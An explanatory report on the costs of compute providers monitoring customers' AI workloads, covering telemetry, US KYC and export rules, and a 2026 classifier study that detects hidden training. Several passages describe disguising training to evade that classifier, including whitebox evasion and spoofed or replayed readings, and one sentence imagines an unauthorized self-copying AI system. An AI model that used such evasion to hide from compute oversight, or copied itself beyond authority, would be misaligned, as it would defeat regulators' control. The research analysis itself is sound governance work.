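# Privacy, trade-secret and civil-liberties costs of monitoring customers' AI workloads

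## What a provider can see of a customer's AI work, and who wants it to look

Training a large AI model, which means adjusting the parameters (numbers) that determine its behavior, takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. Many developers rent their chips from a compute provider, a company that rents out AI chips or data-center capacity. The company or person whose work runs on the chips is the customer, and each computing job is a workload. Data-center machines constantly report measurements such as power draw, temperature and memory use, which engineers call telemetry. A provider that combines telemetry with its account records can often work out who is doing what on its chips. Since about 2023, some researchers and governments have wanted providers to do this for public purposes, mainly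 to find very large or forbidden training runs. The harm would fall on customers and the people who use their products, because the same measurements can expose a model's design, a business plan or, at fine enough detail, personal information.

Suppose a company rents 1,000 NVIDIA H200 chips, a widely used graphics processing unit (GPU), for 90 days to train a language model. Before training starts, the provider knows the company's name, billing address and payment method, and that it wanted chips of one type on a fast shared network. When the company's engineers log in, the provider records their IP addresses, login times, devices and language settings. During training, power meters show the load and network equipment shows how much traffic passes between the machines. The chips may also report how busy they are. The billing system records the hours used.

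A provider can use the invoice to calculate the most computation a customer's training run could have used, without looking at the work itself. An H200 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 1,000 of them running for 90 days can perform at most about 7.7 × 10²⁴. The customer may have trained one model or twenty, or left half the chips idle, but no single training run on those chips can have used more than that. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a detailed proposal for giving providers a part in AI regulation, calls this kind of estimate compute accounting.

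### Five levels of visibility

The provider can learn more by looking more closely. From least to most intrusive, it can examine account and billing records, hardware counters, kernel-level profiles, physical measurements of power or emissions, and the customer's code, data and model.

Any rental produces account and billing records. Heim and colleagues inventoried these records using interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers. Their list includes legal names, phone numbers, government identity documents, bank and tax details, the places from which people use the service, and web cookies that show which sites they visited before. Providers use the records to send bills, sell new services, catch fraud and meet financial record-keeping laws. They also share some of them with other companies for fraud prevention and credit checks, with marketing vendors, and with governments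 that make an enforceable request. A dishonest customer can falsify much of the identity information but can hardly falsify the number of chips and hours, because the provider counts them. Those two figures are especially informative for the largest rentals, since a customer who asks for tens of thousands of chips on a high-bandwidth network is much likelier than others to be planning a large training run.

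Hardware counters are coarse readings that every data-center GPU reports about once a second, and they can be collected without reading code or data. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, supplies two tools for collecting them. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) lets a program query the state of each GPU, though administrators mostly use it through a command-line utility. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* covers utilization, memory, temperature, power, clock speeds and the processes running on the chip. The Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) monitors whole clusters, runs health tests, sends alerts and adds a finer set of activity readings. Plain explanations of these readings come partly from NVIDIA's documentation and partly from the *DCGM Metrics Reference*, which the Kempner Institute, an AI institute at Harvard, wrote for users of its monitoring software.

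| Reading | Tool | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | NVML | Share of time in which the chip had any work at all, however small |
| Memory-interface utilization | NVML | Share of time in which the chip was reading or writing its memory |
| Power, temperature, fan speed | NVML | Electricity the chip draws and the heat it gives off |
| Error counts | NVML | Memory faults, both those the chip corrected and those it could only detect |
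| SM active | DCGM | Share of clock cycles in which the chip's processing blocks ("streaming multiprocessors") had work |
| Tensor active | DCGM | Share of cycles in which the units for matrix arithmetic, the core of AI computing, were running |
| DRAM active | DCGM | Share of cycles in which the chip's memory was moving data; about 80% is the practical ceiling |
| PCIe and NVLink traffic | DCGM | Data passing between the chip and its host machine, and between chips |

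Activity readings reveal more about the customer than error counts and temperatures, which help a technician decide which card to replace. In the 1,000-chip example, weeks of steady matrix arithmetic on every chip at once, with heavy traffic between chips and little to the internet, would look like one large training job. A public chatbot's load would more likely rise and fall over its users' day. Inferring the kind of job from telemetry is called workload classification, and researchers have built programs that do it automatically.

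The counters show only limited detail. NVIDIA describes the DCGM activity readings as "interval averages, not a kernel trace". They show that the matrix units were busy for most of the last second, but not which line of the customer's program kept them busy. Collecting such averages takes little enough computing power that the counters can run all the time. Even with this limited detail, Heim and colleagues concede in a footnote that some kinds of metadata could expose details of a customer's data. Not every provider has the readings, because the software that collects them normally runs inside the machine's operating system, which a customer who rents whole machines usually controls. The provider may therefore depend on the customer to leave a monitoring program in place.

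Kernel-level profiling goes below that limit. A kernel is a small program that the GPU runs, such as one matrix multiplication, and a training run launches enormous numbers of them. A profiler records what each kernel was, when it started and how long it took. The sequence follows the structure of the model, layer by layer, so developers profile their own code to find slow steps but would not want a provider to do it. Profiling also slows the work it measures, so a provider could hardly run it for long without the customer noticing. The table of collected data in Heim and colleagues has no entry for kernel traces.

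Physical measurement needs no software on the customer's machine. Its everyday form is the power meter. An H200 chip can draw up to 700 watts, so a thousand of them can draw up to 700 kilowatts before counting servers and cooling, a load no data center could overlook. Providers already track power for each cluster to keep their service healthy. European Union law also requires operators of data centers with 500 kilowatts or more of installed IT capacity to report energy figures and incoming and outgoing data traffic, though these describe the site and not each customer. The intrusive form of physical measurement uses instruments that sample a chip's power draw or radio emission very finely. Such a by-product of computing is called a side channel when someone can infer secrets from it. Both forms belong to the same level because they use the same method, but a probe beside a chip could reveal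 far more than a meter on a rack.

The most intrusive level covers the customer's code, training data and model weights (the model's learned parameters). Once a customer offers its model to the public, it also includes whatever users type. Providers typically cannot keep or inspect any of this, and Heim and colleagues stress that providers design their services that way. Access controls, contracts and encryption restrict access, but inspection remains physically possible because a chip normally has to hold data in readable form while it computes. Confidential computing, which runs the workload in a sealed part of the chip, is meant to prevent this.

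Providers already use much of this data in ordinary business. They bill customers from account records and metered hours, and maintain their systems using power and network measurements and, at some providers, hardware counters. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. The providers said such technical measurements were often already available and helped them understand customers' workloads and tune the service. Google and Alibaba have published some data of this kind for researchers. To detect abuse, providers rely mostly on account information, such as who logs in, from where, and with whose credit card. Customers' content becomes relevant under particular laws that impose reporting duties on providers, such as those on child sexual abuse material.

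Monitoring rented chips is often confused with scanning the prompts people send to a hosted model. An AI company that sells access to its own hosted model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, receives every prompt as text because the model needs it to answer, and the company can scan those prompts for misuse under its terms with its users. Heim and colleagues exclude such ready-made services from their definition of a compute provider. A provider that rents chips to a chatbot company has no agreement with the chatbot's users, who may never have heard of it, and does not need to read what they write to do its job. Microsoft, Google and Amazon both rent out chips and sell access to hosted models, but we can infer little about what they may see when renting out chips from what they may see when selling model access.

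### Why anyone wants the data for oversight

Governments that try to regulate large AI models learn about them mostly from the developers, who may have reasons to leave things out. A provider can check a developer's account against its own records of computing use. Heim and colleagues imagine a customer that declares it used a cluster for several small models, each below the legal reporting threshold. The provider compares the declaration with the pattern of use and refers a mismatch to the regulator, much as a bank asks about a suspicious transfer. The records would also help investigators trace who built a system after it had caused harm. Because only a few customers rent chips on the relevant scale, Heim and colleagues expect the burden to stay small and propose to ignore the vast majority of workloads. Their scheme tends to grow, though, because a developer could split its training among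 several providers to stay under a threshold. They therefore want providers to report in a standard form that lets someone add up the pieces, and whoever did so would have a fuller picture of a customer's computing than any single provider.

Export control is a second reason. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a company that cannot buy the chips may still be able to rent them in a third country. Stopping that depends mainly on knowing who the customer is and who owns it. The last reason is control over AI systems themselves. A provider can refuse chips to a customer, and it could in principle refuse them to an AI system operating without anyone's authority. Heim and colleagues give the example of a system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Providers can easily cut off an account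 and routinely do, but Heim and colleagues judged that in 2024 a provider could not cut off one particular model without looking directly at the customer's code or data. Account records provide much of the information needed to enforce export rules, and hardware counters may reveal large training runs, but identifying one dangerous model would require the most intrusive access of the three.

### What the American rules ask providers to know

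President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, in October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. It also directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any transaction in which a foreign person trained a large model that could aid malicious cyber activity. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the order set the threshold for such models at 10²⁶ operations on a very large cluster. The company with 1,000 chips and 90 days would reach about a thirteenth of that number of operations. Heim and colleagues wanted the duties to cover American customers at the frontier as well. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the provider rules took effect.

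Those rules had got as far as a proposal, which the Commerce Department published on January 29, 2024. It would have created a know-your-customer rule, a duty to verify who one's customers are, on the model of banking (KYC for short). The text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, specifies what a provider must collect from a foreign customer before opening an account:

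- name, address, email address and telephone number, and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- the means and source of payment, down to card numbers or cryptocurrency wallet addresses;
- the IP addresses from which the customer gets access, with the date and time of each access;
- the owners behind the customer, meaning anyone who controls it or holds at least 25% of it.

Providers would have had to keep these records for at least two years after an account was closed or last used. The rule did not cover accounts whose customer and owners were all US persons, but providers would have had to check this, so Americans would have faced questions too. Providers could also have put an account under "enhanced monitoring" while checking an identity.

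The proposal covered telemetry through an annual certification, in which each provider would certify its program to the department and describe, among other things, the tools it used to detect training runs that could produce a dangerous model. The provider could choose the tools. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the law firm Fenwick's summary by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, adds that a provider would have to file a report whenever it knew of a covered training transaction. It also lists civil fines of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and up to 20 years in prison for willful violations. AGORA lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a text collected in March 2025. By then, one of the two executive orders behind the proposal had been revoked. The other, from January 2021, concerned foreign cyberattacks,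 not AI.

Since then the American approach has moved to export law. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made some sales of H200-class chips to China possible. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires, among other things, that the buyer have "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. License applicants must also list any remote users who are based, or have a parent company, in one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

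The rule with the widest reach for providers is a BIS interim final rule in force since November 19, 2026. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts, so a data center abroad could lawfully rent to a company that could not lawfully buy the chips. The new rule requires a license from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

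According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold for "significant" is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, at one data center or across several that work as a linked whole. TPP, the measure of chip computing power in US export rules, is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The company with 1,000 chips would be over it, although the same cluster fell far short of the threshold in the 2023 order. That order measured the total computation that went into a model, while the new threshold measures how much computing power a customer can use at one time, regardless of how long they use it or what they use it for.

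Above all, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including on who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If a data center starts to provide computing power above the threshold to such companies after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs a license then. Data centers that already did so before the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

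Two features of the rule give a provider reasons to read hardware counters, though these duties don't require it. First, the license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for an online shop or a social network. A provider that wants to rely on that exemption has to know what its customer is running, which an ownership check does not reveal. Second, the rule uses a test of "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, and the authorities can infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to look. A provider whose own telemetry pointed to a forbidden use would have trouble claiming it did not know. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to concentrate on the threshold and on how BIS will add up linked sites.

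## The case that coarse measurements are enough and reveal little

Researchers who favor monitoring claim that coarse measurements are enough to show whether a customer is training a large model, and that these measurements reveal so little about customers that collecting them barely reduces their privacy. Until 2026, there was little evidence for either claim.

### The proposals of 2024

The idea that providers should do this work for regulators took its present form in two papers from early 2024. Heim and colleagues describe providers as record keepers and verifiers. As a record keeper, a provider only has to keep orderly records of what it already collects, so that the authorities can ask for them later. As a verifier, it checks its customers' identities and what they declare, much as airlines check passengers' identities for governments.

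Under the scheme, a regulator could get high-level usage figures on request, but the provider would keep detailed records confidential unless an investigation or a court case required them. The provider would report a customer only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. It would not directly access the customer's code or data, because Heim and colleagues considered such access "not acceptable".

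Heim and colleagues thought coarse measurements could be enough because a large training run, with its steady load and heavy traffic between chips, looks unlike most other work even from the outside. A provider could list the few hardware configurations capable of such a run, record how known workloads behave on them, and ask any customer who rents one what it is for. Software would compare the answer with the telemetry, and staff would follow up where the software was unsure. Earlier work gave this approach some support, since a 2022 classifier had told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly generated their own test workloads on a few types of machine, and Heim and colleagues doubted that the figure would hold in a commercial data center. They wrote that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

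Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) warned in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that crude workload monitoring is "potentially disastrous", with serious risks to privacy and human rights, because almost everything people do now involves computing. A regulator that gathered usage reports from every developer would also become a prime target for spies, and a departing employee could take valuable knowledge to a developer's competitor. The paper's main remedy is to limit the rules' scope, leaving out consumer devices and small buyers and applying know-your-customer checks only to those who directly buy very large amounts of computing power. The paper estimates that data-center AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

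They estimated that 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2023 executive order, would cost at least $100 million, which they thought no consumer, university lab or start-up could afford. That figure understates the cost. In a footnote, they calculate the cost of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the estimated size of the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4, by assuming that each NVIDIA H100 chip costs $5.60 an hour and runs at 30% of its peak speed. On the same assumptions, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $520 million.

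Other thresholds are much lower. The 760 or so H200 chips that reach the threshold in the American export rule of November 2026 would rent for about $100,000 a day at $5.60 an hour each. That rule serves a different purpose, but it shows how much the reach of monitoring depends on whoever sets the threshold. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a threshold that is high today could cover a sizable part of the industry as computing use grows. They recommend that regulators review such thresholds at least once a year. They also hope new technology will reduce what a regulator receives, perhaps to a single yes or no on whether the customer complied.

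None of this established that the method would work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) listed as unsolved whether providers could classify workloads reliably from the high-level data they already collect while preserving customers' privacy. It listed the classification of workloads that customers deliberately disguise as a separate unsolved problem. It also cautioned that governments could use hardware monitoring to surveil people using the same chips legitimately.

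### An experiment with nine readings

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) gives the fullest answer so far. Robi Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Sabiha Tajdari at the University of Virginia. They used only nine readings, taken once a second from NVML, NVIDIA's standard query tool: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host machine. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 supplies these readings, and collecting them does not measurably slow the customer's work. By contrast, kernel-level profiling added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time in another study they cite.

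The researchers carried out 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200 for data centers. The paper's text gives 162 distinct workloads, but its table adds up to 149. In 867 runs the chips trained a model, and in 421 of those the researchers disguised the training as something else. Another 352 runs were inference, mostly with language models of up to 671 billion parameters. The remaining 185 did not involve AI and included physics simulation, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

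From these recordings the researchers built a random forest, a common type of classifier made of decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases through a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power draw varied by more than a certain amount. The program that builds the tree tries many tests on labeled examples and keeps the ones that best separate training from everything else. A single tree tends to fit the accidents of its examples. A forest has many trees, each grown from a random sample of the examples and with a random choice of possible tests at each step, so their errors differ and partly cancel out. This forest has 400 trees. If x stands for the measurements from one stretch of time and pᵢ(x) for tree i's estimate of the probability that the chip was training, the forest's estimate is their average:

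p(x) = (p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + p₄₀₀(x)) / 400

The user then chooses a cut-off above which to raise a flag. A regulator who wanted to catch every hidden training run would set it lower than a provider that did not want to accuse paying customers.

The trees work on 166 features that summarize the 270 readings from each 30-second window. Most are averages, spreads and extremes, but some capture rhythm, such as how closely power draw at one moment resembles power draw ten seconds earlier. Training has a marked rhythm because the program repeatedly runs the model to produce outputs, works out how to correct the parameters, and updates them. A snapshot would not be enough to identify training. In a separate test on an H100, the researchers calculated how much arithmetic the chip does for each byte it moves from memory, a ratio engineers often use to characterize workloads. Of 286 configurations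 that were not training, 101 fell within the range typical of training. A language model taking in a prompt had almost the same ratio as training.

The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of the windows in runs kept out of its training data. It caught 98.9% of the windows in which a chip was training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. The paper presents these as results for undisguised work, but the 1,396 runs they cover must include hundreds of disguised ones. The classifier had usually been trained on other runs of the same workload. A version trained only on undisguised work averaged 97.6% on ordinary workloads that were entirely new to it.

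How much a false-positive rate of 3% matters depends on how common training is among the work a provider monitors. In the experiment, training made up roughly half of the windows, and 97% of the flags were correct. If a provider instead monitored all its customers, and training took up only 1% of their time, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 of every 10,000 windows and wrongly flag about 303, so about three in four flags would be wrong. Narrow tailoring would therefore improve accuracy as well as privacy, since training is much more common among customers who rent thousands of connected chips. A provider could also wait for many flags before acting, as a day contains 2,880 such windows. That would remove random errors but would not help a customer whose legitimate work always looks like training. The experiment does not show how often that would happen over days or weeks, because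 its runs lasted less than three minutes on average.

The classifier transferred well to new hardware. The researchers left out one GPU model at a time, trained the classifier on the other eight, and tested it on the one left out. It scored 100% on every model except the B200, where it scored 99.4% according to the text and 99.8% according to the table. Many of the workloads had probably also run on the other GPUs, so this tests unfamiliar chips more than unfamiliar work. Still, a regulator would not need to collect new examples every time NVIDIA released a chip, and a provider could use a classifier that someone else had built. Variety in the training examples matters, however. Classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-center chips.

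*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, another 2026 study, reached a similar result with less information. It used only power readings from a single GPU, though sampled at a high frequency. The researchers gave their program only examples of training Meta's Llama language models. The program rated the training of Alibaba's Qwen language models as similar to those examples, and rated inference and the training of an image model as much less similar.

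### Why training is hard to hide

Proponents have a physical reason to expect such results to last. To answer a question, a model makes a forward pass, which turns an input into an output. Training needs the same forward pass, followed by a backward pass that calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as many operations as inference on it, plus a small number for updating the parameters. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training also uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. A developer can spread that energy use over time or do less training, but any training that changes the model still uses the extra energy. If a disguise halves the speed of training, the developer needs twice as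 many chip-hours, which at the 2024 prices would add another $520 million to a run of 10²⁶ operations.

The argument is good on cost but less useful for identifying a particular workload. Someone reading a power meter does not know how many tokens the chip has processed, so they cannot see the ratio of three directly. The real ratio can also differ from three, because moving data takes energy and because memory speed limits a model generating text one token at a time more than arithmetic does. Average power does tend to differ in practice. Microsoft researchers found that inference drew less power than training in the company's data centers. But the version of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari propose for actual use ignores absolute power levels when it separates training from inference. It relies on the rhythm and shape of the readings over time, so that a customer could not fool it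 by imitating the power level of another chip or workload.

The researchers tested how well disguises work over five rounds. In each round they devised new ways to make training look like something else, measured how many got past the classifier, and then retrained it. This produced 20 families of disguise. In the most important test, they trained the classifier on 19 families and checked whether it could catch the remaining one, as a regulator would have to do when a developer invented a new disguise.

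| Disguises | Families | Caught by a classifier trained only on undisguised work | Caught by a classifier trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Round 2 | 6 | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Round 3 | 2 | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Round 4, one GPU | 3 | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Round 4, several GPUs | 4 | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Round 5, designed with full knowledge of the classifier | 2 | not reported | 43–87% |

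The classifier caught a disguise every time once it had examples of it. It caught an average of 95.2% across families of disguises it had not seen, or 92.2% including the two designed with full knowledge of the classifier. The average includes one family from the first round that it caught only 59% of the time.

The most encouraging result for regulators of frontier AI is the detection rate of at least 99.6% for training spread over several GPUs, because no one can train a leading model on a single chip. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this rate partly to the traffic between chips over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection. NVLink traffic is not one of their nine readings, so the classifier could have picked it up only through its effect on the others, such as power draw. The largest machine they tested had eight GPUs, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands spread over many machines. They expect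 the constant communication in such a run to make it even more distinctive, but they have not tested this. They also did not test a service that answers many users at once. Large customers' legitimate inference usually takes this form, and it is the workload a provider would most need to tell apart from training.

The 43–87% figure comes from single-GPU training by an opponent who could study the classifier's inner workings. Rahman and Tajdari call this a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the detector, so opponents would normally have this access. A commercial provider can keep its classifier secret more easily than the parties to a treaty can.

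### What the provider collects and what it could infer

Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving and "content-agnostic". They say the classifier observes physical effects of computation, such as power, temperature and utilization, without access to model weights, training data or hyperparameters (settings a developer chooses, such as the number of layers in a model). In one passage they also exclude application logic, meaning what the customer's program does. They conclude that a provider needs no access to the content a GPU is processing to tell whether it is training a model.

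This is correct as a description of the classifier's inputs, since none of the nine readings is a weight, a line of code or a document. But someone might still be able to infer a hyperparameter from them. The readings have no field for "training" either, yet the classifier in the experiment could infer it. With different labels on the same recordings, a provider could try to build a classifier that recognized a type of model, a change of method or a particular customer's habits. Rahman and Tajdari did not test this, so their results neither confirm nor rule out such leaks.

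There are reasons to expect coarse measurements to reveal some details of a customer's workload. Memory in use limits how large a model the chip can be holding. For example, 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each take up 140 gigabytes. The rhythm of power draw, which the classifier already uses, depends partly on how many examples the model processes at a time. In *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, training BERT, an older type of language model, looked more like Llama training than training an image model did, so the power trace carried some information about the kind of model. Earlier researchers recovered the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, although their probe sampled far faster than once a second.

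The slow pace of the readings is a better argument for privacy than the nature of the inputs. Nine whole-number readings per chip each second, in the study's units, can carry at most about 100 bits. A busy chip serving a chatbot can produce a thousand tokens a second, and even well-compressed text needs several bits per token, so the readings are too sparse to contain what the chatbot's users write. Coarse telemetry protects the customer's trade secrets much less well, because the number of layers and the other main settings of a model's design fit into a few dozen bits and stay the same for weeks, which gives an observer plenty of time to narrow them down.

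Even the classifier's answer can be a secret. A yes or no for each chip every 30 seconds, stored for three months, shows when a company started a training run, how many chips it used and when it stopped. A competitor could use this to estimate how much computing power went into the model. Sastry and colleagues point out that leading AI companies increasingly withhold that figure because it helps rivals judge how much they would need to invest to catch up.

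A provider could reduce this exposure by keeping less data. The classifier is almost as accurate with five seconds of readings (98.15%) as with 30, and the method doesn't require the provider to store them after making a judgment. It could discard the readings and keep only flags for customers above a high threshold. But customers would then have no readings to use in contesting a flag, and an auditor could not check the provider's work. The case for monitoring is strongest when it covers only large customers and the provider deletes most of what it measures. Whether real systems would stay that way depends on rules about storage and use.

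### Readings that no one has altered

All of these results assume that the readings are genuine. Readings that nobody has altered are accurate. Rahman and Tajdari compared a GPU's reported power with a meter at the wall socket for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. For ordinary workloads, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt that the chip reported. But software passes the readings on, and anyone who controls that software can replace them with false ones or replay old ones from an innocent workload.

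The paper considers two kinds of opponent. The first is a customer who rents GPU time and controls its own programs but not the operating system or the hardware, so it cannot alter the readings. The second is a data center owner who controls all the software and wants to hide training from an outside regulator. The paper sets three conditions for monitoring the owner. The chip must deliver its readings through a path the owner cannot tamper with, it must sign them so that no one can swap them in transit, and the monitoring program must prove that no one has modified it.

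Customers who rent whole machines usually control the operating system, so they do not fit the first description. They are also the customers most likely to train large models. Their provider would need some of the same protections as the regulator. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that current GPUs offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust and that well-funded opponents can modify them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoided the software and identified the type of workload with 97% accuracy from a probe on the GPU's power supply, which someone would have to install in the data center. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their result depends on the three protections, and say the remaining hardware-security problem is whether anyone can build chips that provide them.

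## What cloud customers and providers object to

Cloud customers and providers object to monitoring mainly on commercial grounds. A record of when a company used its chips, and how heavily, can reveal its plans to a competitor even if nobody reads its code. Customers also have reason to distrust the companies that would keep such records, because some sell competing AI models and others have weak security. Providers add that monitoring rules would be expensive, drive away customers, and miss the people regulators want to catch.

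### What a rival could learn from a usage record

Suppose the company in the earlier example rents its 1,000 H200 chips for 90 days, from March 2 to May 30. The invented record below contains no code, data or model weights.

| Dates | What the record shows | What a competitor might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| March 2–22 | Dozens of short jobs, none on more than 64 chips | The company is still testing designs |
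| March 23–31 | One job on all 1,000 chips, which stops abruptly | The main training run began and failed |
| April 1–2 | Almost no activity | Engineers are looking for the fault |
| April 3–May 20 | One steady job on all 1,000 chips | The second attempt ran to the end |
| May 21–30 | Many medium-sized jobs; on 100 chips, the load rises each morning and falls each night | Engineers are refining the model while staff or early customers try it |
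| From June 15 | A booking for 2,000 more chips, half of them in Frankfurt | The company will launch in mid-June and expects European users |

A competitor could also put numbers on this. At the 2024 price of $5.60 per chip-hour, the failed run cost about $1.2 million. The successful run used at most 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ if the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so the total computation C for a model with N parameters and D tokens is

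C ≈ 6 × N × D

DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that training on about 20 tokens per parameter produced the best model for a given amount of computation. If the company followed that rule, C is about 120 × N², where C is the training computation and N is the number of parameters. That gives a model of about 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. Many developers now train smaller models on far more text, so this estimate of the model's size could be several times too high. A competitor could still use it to judge which class of product to expect.

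A competitor who knew all this in late May could bring forward its launch or cut its prices the week before. A supplier could hold out for better terms, knowing that the company had just lost nine days and could not risk another delay. After the launch, the number of chips answering users' questions would follow demand closely, so the record would provide a daily estimate of sales, which investors normally wait months to see.

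The invoice would show only the 1,000 chips, the 90 days and the June booking. The failed run, the restart and the move from training to inference appear in activity readings or job-scheduler logs, which customers who rent whole machines can keep to themselves. A duty to monitor these customers would therefore create records that do not exist today. The most common reply to the objection, that providers already hold the data, is true only of the billing data for these customers.

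Some of the information in a usage record is already public. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites a $1.2 billion deal in which the Chinese company Tencent got access to 15,000 NVIDIA B200 chips from a Japanese provider, so Tencent's competitors know the number and type of chips and the price. The timing of individual runs is more valuable and rarely becomes public. A competitor could misread it, though, because an abrupt stop might be planned maintenance and two unrelated projects might share the chips.

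### Providers that sell competing models

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out chips and also train their own models. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. A customer in Anthropic's position may worry that someone in the cloud business will pass information to colleagues in the model business. Even without technical details, a planned launch date would be useful to them. The customer could hardly prove the leak, because companies move their launch dates for many reasons.

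Regulators have acted on a similar worry in online retail. Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also competes with them as a retailer. In 2020 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon was using sellers' private sales data to guide its own retail decisions. Amazon disagreed, but in 2022 it made a binding commitment not to use such data in its retail business, and the Commission closed the case without finding a violation. The European Union's Digital Markets Act now forbids the largest platforms to use business customers' non-public data to compete with them. The act applies to a cloud service only if the Commission has designated that service.

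Monitoring could worsen this conflict of interest. A cloud engineer today has little reason to ask whether a customer's job is training or inference. Under a monitoring rule, someone at the provider would have to ask, and would record the answer. The provider could confine that work to a compliance team, bar the team by contract from sharing what it learns, and delete the readings after each check. It would have a strong motive to keep these promises, since a customer who spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year can switch providers. Anthropic rents from Google, which suggests that large customers find such protections good enough for the data providers collect now, but doesn't show whether they would accept the same protections for a running record of their training.

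Customers' reactions to another kind of safety monitoring suggest what they might object to in workload monitoring. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reported, citing the technology news site The Information, that some large companies had limited which outside AI models their employees may use and for which tasks. The concerns began in June, when Anthropic changed its policies to let it retain customers' data from its flagship model, Fable, saying it would do so only to check for misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that by default they do not train on data from companies with enterprise contracts, but both collect metadata from them. OpenAI says it uses the metadata to understand how people use its services, and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymizes what it collects. Some customers still complained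 that they could not tell what the metadata included.

These companies were buying access to hosted models rather than renting chips, but their case is close to that of cloud customers whose AI workloads are monitored. The policy change had a safety purpose and the company promised not to exploit the data, but some customers still reduced their use.

### Records that outsiders can reach

A customer who does not want to rent from a rival can go to a "neocloud", a newer company whose main business is renting out GPUs, but other customers there may be able to see its information. From April to July 2026 the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters at 25 providers for a rating it publishes. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes several faults that let one customer see another's information.

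At one provider the fault lay in the monitoring system itself. The testers noticed that their dashboard showed a machine belonging to someone else. The provider corrected the display, but the testers then found that it separated customers only on the screen. The access key behind the dashboard could still read logs and measurements for every customer of the provider, including banks, telecom companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The testers could see:

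- live GPU utilization and the traffic between chips;
- the names of customers' projects;
- how many requests each customer's models were answering, and how quickly;
- in the case of resellers, who *their* customers were.

These are almost the same facts as in the invented record above, but with project names, which would remove much of the guesswork about what each job was for. The provider had collected them in the ordinary business of running its service and letting customers monitor their own machines, so a ban on regulatory monitoring would not have prevented this leak. But if a regulator had required providers to keep such telemetry for months, an intruder could have taken a longer history.

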